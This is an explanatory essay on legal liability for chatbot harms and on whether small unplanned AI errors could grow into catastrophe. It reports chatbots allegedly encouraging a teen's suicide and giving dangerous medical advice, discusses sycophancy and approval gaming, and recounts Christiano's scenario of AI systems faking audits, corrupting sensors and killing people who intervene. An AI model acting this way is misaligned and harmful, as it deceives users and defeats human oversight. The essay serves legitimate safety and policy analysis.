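Unlike painkillers, chatbots leave a written record that can serve as evidence. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. In another suit, described in Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026), parents allege that ChatGPT advised their 19-year-old to take a fatal combination of drugs. If the allegations are true, the transcripts should show what the chatbot recommended and when. The parents would still have to prove that the advice led to the deaths, but they would have much better evidence than a patient who had a heart attack after taking a painkiller.

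### Two deaths and two lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, and he became deeply attached to one of them. According to his mother's complaint, he grew withdrawn and his schoolwork suffered. His parents took him to a therapist, who didn't know about the app and blamed social media. He died by suicide on 28 February 2024.

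His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google in October 2024. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Tech Policy Press. The defendants argued that the app wasn't a product and that the constitutional right to free speech protected its output. The second argument had plenty of precedent, as AEI, a think tank, notes that American courts have often dismissed claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led to a suicide.

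Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go forward on 21 May 2025. She wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, Futurism reports, but let the product claims proceed. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, the app counted as a product only where the defect lay in its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

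That limit could matter a great deal for misleading answers. A chatbot's insistence that it is a real person looks like a design choice, but a false statement about a medicine looks more like an idea or expression, and a developer would certainly say so. The plaintiff would do better to argue that the defect lies in the training that made such statements likely. The ruling doesn't settle whether that argument would work. The law professor Eric Goldman warns that early victories like Garcia's may offer plaintiffs false hope. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he also says that such suits could end up extinguishing the AI industry.

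The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before the case reached trial, and KION reports that the defendants settled four other cases too. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings, and the companies didn't disclose the terms. The settlement may have compensated the families, but it gave other developers no ruling to follow and didn't establish what was wrong with the app.

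Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, his parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and dissuaded him from telling them. They sued on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI published a list of planned safeguards the same day.

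In February 2026 a judge grouped the case with eleven others, over the Raines' objection, and paused them all until a trial judge could take over. The court file, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), includes a petition from other plaintiffs who describe "heightened sycophancy" as one of the design features that made users dependent on ChatGPT. The litigation could test whether a fault produced partly by training on approval counts as a product defect. But OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, as the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the court was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August.

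| Event | *Garcia* | *Raine* |
|---|---|---|
| Death | February 2024 | April 2025 |
| Lawsuit | 8 months after the death | 4 months after the death |
| Major change by the company | 20 months after the death, a ban on open-ended chat for teenagers | 5 months after the death, parental controls |
| Legal outcome | Settlement after 22 months | No verdict after 20 months |

*Google, Character.AI Agree to Settle US Lawsuit Over Teen's Suicide* dates Character.AI's ban to October 2025, a year after Garcia sued. OpenAI introduced its parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. Both companies acted before any court ordered them to, so a lawsuit can prompt a repair long before a verdict. It is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed, because the companies also faced newspaper coverage and political pressure, including US Senate testimony by Garcia and Adam Raine's father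 in September 2025.

The true lags are also longer, because these are counted from a death rather than from the fault's first appearance. Setzer used the app for more than ten months before he died. Neither change necessarily repaired the underlying model. Character.AI's ban protected teenagers from a hazard, but adults could go on talking to the same chatbots.

Courts can move much faster when someone asks for a narrow order. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions about her. OpenAI had already suspended his account. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that about a week after she sued, a judge ordered the company to keep the account locked. The order protected one person from one user, so the judge didn't have to decide whether the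 model was defective or how to retrain it.

### When suing isn't worth it

The economist Steven Shavell set out the main limits of liability in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability makes a company pay after it has done harm, while regulation sets rules in advance. He argued that liability is a weak incentive when the harm could exceed the company's means. For example, a company worth $50 billion might run a one-in-1,000 risk of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $50 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

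Liability also works poorly when victims are unlikely to sue, which Shavell attributed to harm that may be spread thinly across many people, take years to appear, or be hard to trace to anyone. A hidden error in a chatbot's answers can cause harm with all three features. If bad tax advice costs a million people $20 each, the total loss is $20 million, but no victim would pay a lawyer to recover $20.

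Shavell also considered the cost of administering liability and regulation, and who knows more about the risk. Companies usually understand their products better than regulators do, which favours liability because a company that has to pay for accidents can choose the cheapest way to prevent them. AI developers know far more about their models than outsiders do, but a developer that judges its model by users' approval may know no more than anyone else about the errors users approve of. A regulator that ran its own tests, or compared reports from many companies, might find those errors first.

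State governments can act on thinly spread harm because they can sue on behalf of many consumers at once. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, and that the states also dispute its claim that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable". The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking. The states treat sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. Oregon's separate suit, filed in November, seeks at least $2 billion and stronger safeguards, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

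Consumer protection law is better suited than product liability to errors whose harm is spread across many users, because it depends largely on whether a company misled people about its product. A state may not have to trace each user's loss. But the states' claims are still allegations, and a company could address some of them by advertising its product more modestly, without changing the AI's answers.

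Social media cases give an early indication of how courts treat the two kinds of harm. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that verdicts in New Mexico and California in March 2026 held companies liable for harm to minors. But Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by school districts, which sought to recover their costs from social media's effects on the mental health of thousands of children.

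### Paying in advance for a disaster

After a true catastrophe there might be no solvent company to sue, or no court to sue it in. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a smaller accident, and the accident shows that it could have caused a far worse one, the court would add punitive damages to cover the larger risk. In simplified form:

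punitive damages = expected harm too large to compensate / chance of the smaller accident

Suppose releasing a system carries a one-in-a-million risk of $10 trillion in damage, an expected harm of $10 million. If the same fault has a one-in-100 chance of causing a smaller accident that someone can sue over, punitive damages after that accident would be $1 billion. The developer's expected cost before release is then one hundredth of $1 billion, or $10 million, equal to the expected harm it imposed on everyone else.

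American law would have to change a lot. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. If the smaller accident caused $10 million in damage, the award in this example would be 100 times the ordinary damages. A court would also need a credible estimate of a one-in-a-million risk.

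Weil's proposal is also harder to apply to approval gaming, because it requires a smaller accident that people recognise and can trace to the dangerous fault. A chatbot that prescribes a fatal dose would provide such an accident, but a model that slowly makes its users' judgment worse might not.

A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues for strict liability along similar lines. It says the strongest objection is that this would inhibit innovation, and replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This reply is incomplete, because developers don't receive all the benefits of their models. If a model is worth $10 billion to society and does $2 billion of harm, but earns its developer only $1 billion, full liability would keep a very useful product off the market.

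The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model bill that would make developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable. It would also forbid contracts that force users into private arbitration, and let victims sue for up to six years after discovering an injury. The six-year rule would help people who learn years later that a chatbot's advice harmed them, but not people who never find out.

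### Europe's new directive

The European Union has changed its no-fault liability rules, which do not require proof of a developer's intent or carelessness. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products remain under a 1985 directive.

| Issue | What the new directive does |
|---|---|
| Software | Counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software developed outside a business |
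| Defects | Lets courts consider a product's ability to keep learning, and holds makers responsible for faulty updates and missing safety updates |
| Evidence | Lets courts order a company to disclose evidence once the injured person has made a plausible case, and presumes a defect if it refuses |
| Burden of proof | Leaves the burden on the injured person, but lets a court presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true |

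The rules on evidence would have helped the British sub-postmasters, whose accusers had the records of Horizon's errors. The same rules should also help someone injured by a chatbot, who can see her own conversation but not the developer's tests or training records.

The directive has two limits that matter for misleading answers. First, it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data, so a person who only loses money on a bad pension has no claim under it. Second, under its preamble, information is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's top court decided that a newspaper was not liable as the maker of a defective product after a reader who followed its health column had a toxic skin reaction. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two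 to five minutes. A chatbot is software, which the new directive covers, but its advice looks a lot like that column, so courts will have to decide where to draw the line between software and information.

The directive also lets a company escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the company's control, although member states may restrict this defence. The company's own ignorance isn't enough. Since researchers have published many tests for sycophancy, a developer that never ran one would struggle to argue that the defect was undiscoverable.

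### Is bad advice a reportable incident?

Requiring developers to report faults could help regulators find them sooner. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, including 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. The Act has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but this category usually excludes general chatbots. The duty was supposed to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027.

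The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers events that "directly or indirectly" lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Misleading medical advice that killed someone could therefore count. A false belief that ended a marriage almost certainly wouldn't, and neither would a million slightly wrong tax returns, unless a regulator treated the lost money as harm to property.

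The definition was written for AI systems, and legislators didn't adapt it when they added rules for models. It fits even dramatic events awkwardly. The Institute applied it to a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and found that only the part about serious harm to property or the environment plausibly applied.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. According to the California State Senate, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. Its examples are model-enabled chemical or biological threats, major cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Misleading advice to one user is very unlikely to qualify, even if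 the user dies. The law does cover a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk, and such a model is much closer to a schemer than to a chatbot that flatters people.

SB 53 creates no new liability for harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the law requires companies to publish safety policies but doesn't require the policies to be good. A company can drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its policy, and no outsider has to verify that the company kept its earlier commitments.

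Both laws also depend on someone connecting a harm to the AI. Setzer's therapist blamed social media because he didn't know about the app, and no reporting duty would have corrected his mistake.

### What Congress is considering

State legislators have been moving away from liability. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for some disasters. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that three later state bills, including SB 53, left out SB 1047's liability provisions and focused on transparency.

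Congress is discussing liability again. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals as they stood on 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main approach | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Revised bill |
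| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | New bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards and developer liability | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on unplanned errors. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so developers couldn't defend themselves by saying that nobody planned those actions. This rule fits an agent that deletes a stranger's files better than it fits a misleading answer, because advice may not count as an action and the person misled is usually the user, not a third party. The Act's government evaluators might do more about approval gaming than its liability rules, because evaluators could test for errors that users don't report.

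Most of its measures would not start until 18 months after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would take effect in the middle of 2028, by which time developers would have replaced today's models several times. The bill may not pass. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the 11, including one that would require incident reports and outside audits, had reached a vote of the full House.

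Two other Senate bills would move liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act would make developers liable for defective designs. According to the text on congress.wiki, the victim would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk. The RISE Act would instead protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how their models work. VentureBeat reports that doctors and lawyers would stay responsible for AI advice they use on clients' behalf. Holding lawyers responsible makes some sense for invented court cases, which they can catch by trying to look them up, but less sense for errors that even a careful lawyer would miss.

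### Which errors the law reaches

| Error | Can anyone trace the harm? | Likely legal response |
|---|---|---|
| A medication schedule that leads to a death | Usually, from the transcript | A product liability suit, and perhaps an incident report in the EU |
| A false booking confirmation | Yes, but the loss is small | A refund or a small claim |
| Tax advice that costs a million people $20 each | Only by comparing many cases | A class action or a state lawsuit, if someone notices the pattern |
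| One-sided advice that helps to end a marriage | Hardly ever | Probably none |

Courts can handle the cases in the first two rows reasonably well, though they take months or years. Consumer law can apply to the third, but the state needs evidence of a pattern that no single user can see. The fourth has no obvious remedy, and few people would want a court to decide whether a chatbot ended a marriage.

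This affects which faults a developer has a financial reason to fix. Suppose one fault injures five people a year, who each win $2 million, while another costs ten million users $5 each without their noticing. The first does $10 million of harm and the second does $50 million, but the company pays only for the first. An attorney general could change that by suing over the second, but someone would have to discover the fault first.

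## Can small unplanned errors add up to catastrophe despite correction?

If a fault costs ten million users $5 each and they don't notice, correction has failed, but the result isn't a catastrophe. Christiano's 2021 short story is the most detailed attempt to show how such failures could lead to catastrophe. It is a stronger reply to the objection than Part I of his 2019 post because its characters do nearly everything that people would do according to the objection.

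### A society that fixes every fault it finds

The story begins with a boom in which AI systems run factories, design new ones, choose investments and write the audits that investors rely on. Soon people can no longer judge a factory design or an investment on its merits, so they judge by results. Their account balances rise, the products sell, and American cities survive simulated wars.

Some of these results turn out to be false. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and the client can't get it out. A factory colludes with its auditors to report fake earnings. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city because the enemy has also corrupted the city's communications so that everything looks fine from outside.

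People respond sensibly. Regulators shut down the fund, and developers change the training to heavily penalize an adviser for choosing a fraud, even one discovered months later. They train on corrected audit figures and watch the cities by satellite. Later they audit the auditors and install so many cameras that a hundred others would record any attempt to tamper with one.

Each repair works in the sense that reports of that kind of trouble stop. But AI systems increasingly design and run the monitoring, which people understand less and less. People stop listening to AI watchdogs, because those trained to be sceptical always warn of dangers they can't demonstrate and ordinary ones always say that all is well. People could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would fall behind militarily. Eventually nobody can tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons without asking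 another AI, which has learned from its training to avoid reports of trouble.

Then the monitoring fails completely. Machines take over the sensors and data centres, replace the incoming data so that every measurement looks perfect, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

The first premise to fail in this story is that repairs work. Each repair removes the faults the current measurements reveal and leaves those they miss, much as raters did with the 1,000 answers. Christiano didn't offer the story as his forecast. He wrote that, compared with what he expected, AI in the story was somewhat harder to align, society was more competent and the outcome was worse. He put each of these at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile of what he thought likely.

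### Where the story needs a planner

Selection alone could produce the first frauds. If developers keep whichever advisers report the largest gains, an adviser that has stumbled on a Ponzi scheme will tend to be kept, even if it foresaw nothing. Selection could also make the frauds harder to recognise after the first repair, because developers will retrain the advisers whose frauds they notice and keep the rest.

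The seizure of the sensors is different because selection reinforces behaviour that has already earned a reward, and no system in the story has seized the world's sensors before. Clumsy attempts would have earned penalties. To succeed the first time, the machines have to work out in advance that controlling the sensors will produce better measurements than honest work would. That requires long-term planning. In the discussion after the story, Christiano described each machine as searching for a plan whose results people would later judge to be good.

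AI may start planning earlier, once training penalizes frauds that are discovered after several months. A good way to avoid such a penalty is to predict what investigators will find. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to AI researchers, Christiano gives the example of a system that gets a low score for breaking a server. It might learn to leave servers alone or to make sure that nobody flags the damage, and he doesn't know which it would learn. So correction could itself lead a system that games approval without planning to start planning how to do it.

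Without planners, the story describes a rich society whose monitoring misses some faults and whose citizens don't understand the machines they rely on. Suppose its reports list empty grain stores as full. An inspector who opens a store will see that it is empty, and no machine will try to stop her. The danger is that nobody thinks to look until there is a famine, and by then people may depend too heavily on the faulty systems to replace them quickly. That would be a disaster, but the society could probably recover. For unplanned errors to cause a catastrophe, something else would have to make the harm permanent.

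### Harm that slows its own repair

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, offers a reason to think small errors could add up to catastrophe despite correction. She describes an "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society and its ability to correct itself, until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She contrasts this with the more familiar fear of a sudden event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control.

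That loss of repair capacity is essential, because otherwise the total harm levels off. If AI errors do 10 units of harm a year and people repair a fifth of all outstanding harm each year, the total settles at 50 units. Now suppose that outstanding harm also weakens the institutions that make repairs, so that the share they repair falls steadily from a fifth to nothing as the total, H, rises from 0 to 400:

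repairs per year = 0.2 × H × (1 − H/400)

Repairs now peak at 20 units a year, when H is 200.

| New harm per year | Where the total settles | Total beyond which it keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59 | 341 |
| 15 | 100 | 300 |
| 19 | 155 | 245 |
| 21 | Nowhere | Any |

A small increase, from 19 to 21 units a year, is enough to make a stable society eventually collapse. At 19 units a year, a war or pandemic that suddenly added 90 more would also start a collapse, whereas at 10 a year the shock would have to exceed 280 units.

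These numbers are invented, and other assumptions would remove the threshold. In this example, the collapse at 21 units a year takes about 120 years, and for about 70 of those years the total grows by less than two units a year. People might not notice such slow growth, but they would have a long time to act.

Kasirzadeh illustrates her argument with a story set in 2040. By then, AI has spread misinformation, eliminated many jobs, expanded surveillance and helped people engineer pathogens. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents, markets crash, and regional conflicts grow into wars. This is a poor example of unplanned error, because somebody has to plan the cyberattack and most of the earlier harm comes from deliberate misuse or economic change. Approval gaming would contribute mainly by leaving people with false beliefs, which would make it harder for them to agree on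 what went wrong.

Some evidence suggests that such errors build on themselves in individual users. For example, flattering chatbots made people surer that they were right. Sharma and colleagues grouped conversations in which Claude might have distorted someone's view of reality, and in most groups the distortion grew as the conversation went on. They argue that the damage compounds because people who act on a false belief end up in circumstances shaped by it. But they studied single conversations, and nobody has measured whether such effects make a society slower to repair its mistakes.

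If small errors do add up to catastrophe, the locality premise fails first, because the harms interact, and the premise that people can recover fails next. Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is much more interconnected, and cites the spread and economic effects of COVID-19. The pandemic shows how fast harm can travel, but the world recovered from it.

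### When institutions no longer need people

Correction could also weaken for reasons unrelated to AI errors. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Workers' pay equals around 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending about 70%. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive, and one that relies on human soldiers has to worry that they might refuse orders.

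If AI does most of this work, institutions lose much of their reason to listen to people. This can happen without any AI seeking power, because companies adopt AI when it is cheaper and governments adopt it because their rivals do. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose the ability to influence their future, even if every AI system follows its instructions.

If this argument is right, all the correction channels could fail at once. Companies respond to complaints because customers can take their money elsewhere, and politicians regulate partly because they need votes. In this scenario people might recognise an error and complain loudly, but nobody with the power to fix it would have an incentive to. The harm would also be hard to reverse, because people could no longer force a change.

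Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments tried to remedy this by taxing AI companies and sharing the money, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. They compare this to states that live on revenue from natural resources and can therefore ignore their citizens.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on approval gaming, since perfectly honest AI could still replace workers, soldiers and officials. Misleading answers could make it worse by persuading people that the change was going well.

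In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes the danger worse. People also organise, strike, vote and fight over new technology, so he finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss at length why the economy, the state and culture might fail to keep one another in check. Still, the lawsuits and bills of 2026 are the kind of opposition Jedlička describes.

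His criticism is strongest against gradual disempowerment, because people notice when they lose their jobs. It is weaker against an accumulation of hidden errors, since people rarely organise against a harm they haven't recognised.

### A few errors in decisions that matter

A rare error can cause a catastrophe if it affects an irreversible decision. During a nuclear crisis, a president might ask an AI adviser whether the enemy is bluffing. If the adviser has learned in training to agree with the person asking, it may confirm what he already believes. Human advisers flatter presidents too, so the AI adds a new danger only if he trusts it more than he trusts them or consults fewer people who disagree.

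A less dramatic example comes from safety research, where developers would like AI to help design the tests and monitors for later, more capable systems. Suppose an AI proposes 100 safety methods, of which 70 work, 20 have flaws that reviewers can see, and 10 have flaws that they can't. The reviewers reject the 20 and approve the other 80, one in eight of which is flawed.

If a developer's safety depends on five approved methods all working, there is about a 49% chance that at least one doesn't. If any one of the five would be enough, the chance that all five fail is about 1 in 33,000. Both figures assume that the methods' flaws are independent. If one model proposed all five and they share a single blind spot, the chance that all five fail is closer to 1 in 8.

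Here the visibility premise fails because the reviewers can't see the flaw, and the recoverability premise may fail because they discover it too late. A monitor that misses a rare danger may produce no complaints until the danger occurs, whereas a chatbot that invents bookings gives its developer thousands of chances a day to notice the fault.

A flawed monitor does harm only when it misses something dangerous, such as a scheming AI or a person using a model to engineer a pathogen. In such cases, approval gaming removes a safeguard, but a planner of some kind probably causes the disaster. This is a more plausible path to catastrophe than a slow accumulation of bad advice, and it means that an AI without any plan could still help a scheming one.

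Current models don't yet seem good enough at this work to fool experts. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, asked models to propose new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the proposals useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The danger will grow when the proposals become convincing, unless reviewers get better at checking them too.

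### Is AI improving faster than people correct it?

A slow correction matters more if AI systems become much more capable in the meantime. METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long skilled people take to do it, and finds the length of task that a model can complete about half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace held throughout a delay, then:

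growth during the delay = 2^(delay in months / 3.6)

| Delay | Length | Growth in task length over such a delay |
|---|---|---|
| From the release of OpenAI's flattering update to its full withdrawal | 5 days | 3% |
| From the Galaxy Note 7's launch to its cancellation | 53 days | 40% |
| From OpenAI's admission that it didn't test for emotional reliance to its new tests | 5 months | 2.6 times |
| From the passage of the SAFE AI Act, if it passes, to the start of most measures | 18 months | 32 times |
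| From Setzer's death to Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for teenagers | 20 months | 47 times |
| From the *Mata* judgment to the first fall in invented court cases | About 3 years | About 1,000 times |

A repair made within a few days applies to much the same technology that failed. If it takes two or three years, developers may have replaced the faulty model several times by then, and users may have given its successors far more responsibility. New safety rules could then address problems that no longer matter much and miss more important ones.

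The comparison suggests that correction could fall behind but can't prove that it will. A model that can complete longer tasks doesn't necessarily make more errors or do more harm, and METR's estimate doesn't measure how fast faults grow or how fast people get better at repairing them.

The estimate also comes mostly from software tasks whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to verify. Approval gaming matters most in such work. This limits the comparison but isn't entirely reassuring, because AI that improves faster at producing work than at judging it will be a poor reviewer.

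The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. The task lengths were much less certain, and a plausible error could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Performance at work may differ. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) took the length of task that models complete 80% of the time and compared extrapolations from METR's results with data from inside two AI companies. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. The last rows of the table therefore probably overstate how much more AI could do in practice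 after such a delay.

### Could AI repair the damage?

Rapid progress could also help the defenders, because the recovery Carl Shulman describes in his reply to Christiano's 2019 post depends on fairly trustworthy AI to build better AI and undo the damage. A flattering chatbot might be a temporary problem if its successor could find the people the chatbot misled and explain the mistake.

Another commenter, SoerenMind, pointed out that a slightly misaligned AI might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment, so Shulman's plan works best if people can check the AI's solutions. But if they can, supervising the AI was already fairly easy.

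How serious this is depends on the error. If an AI finds that a cited case is invented, a lawyer can easily confirm it, but nobody can look up whether a safety method will work on a model that doesn't exist yet. People also have to suspect that something is wrong before they ask an AI to fix it.

Christiano thought people would probably avoid catastrophe. Even in most of the cases where they fail, he expected them to prevent the most blatant failures for a long time. For example, a plot to corrupt the world's sensors would usually pass through earlier stages that a weaker AI could recognise and report. In his talk, he put the probability of the outcomes he feared at "tens of percent" and said that experiments would probably reveal the problem in advance if it was real.

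His optimism depends partly on time. He said he expects a better outcome than the one in his 2021 story mainly because he expects people to have longer to solve these problems and to make more progress. The story takes roughly 3 years to go from a slightly strange world to the end, and he considered anything from 3 to 30 years plausible. He thought a much faster transition would be scarier and a much slower one less so.

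### Failing everywhere at once

A catastrophe requires correction to fail almost everywhere. Christiano accepts in his talk that one misbehaving AI normally wouldn't matter much, because other systems would oppose it or alert people. Richard Ngo made a similar point in the discussion of the 2019 post. He argued that the world might not recover if every world leader launched a coup at the same time, but that this doesn't make such coups likely, because the leaders would need a way to coordinate. Wei Dai, another AI researcher, replied that many Chinese military commanders became warlords in the early twentieth century without much coordination.

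Unplanned errors aren't coordinated, so they need a common cause to add up to catastrophe. Shared models and training methods could be that cause. Models from different companies already make many of the same mistakes, and an AI reviewer may miss an error for the same reason that another AI made it.

But even if every AI system shared a blind spot, evidence from other sources would remain. Merck's placebo group, Patterson's ice and Fujitsu's error records all revealed faults that the product's users couldn't have established alone. A hospital that counts deaths or an inspector who opens a grain store can likewise reveal AI errors, however many models miss them. In Christiano's story, people gradually lose these outside checks as AI systems take over the work of checking.
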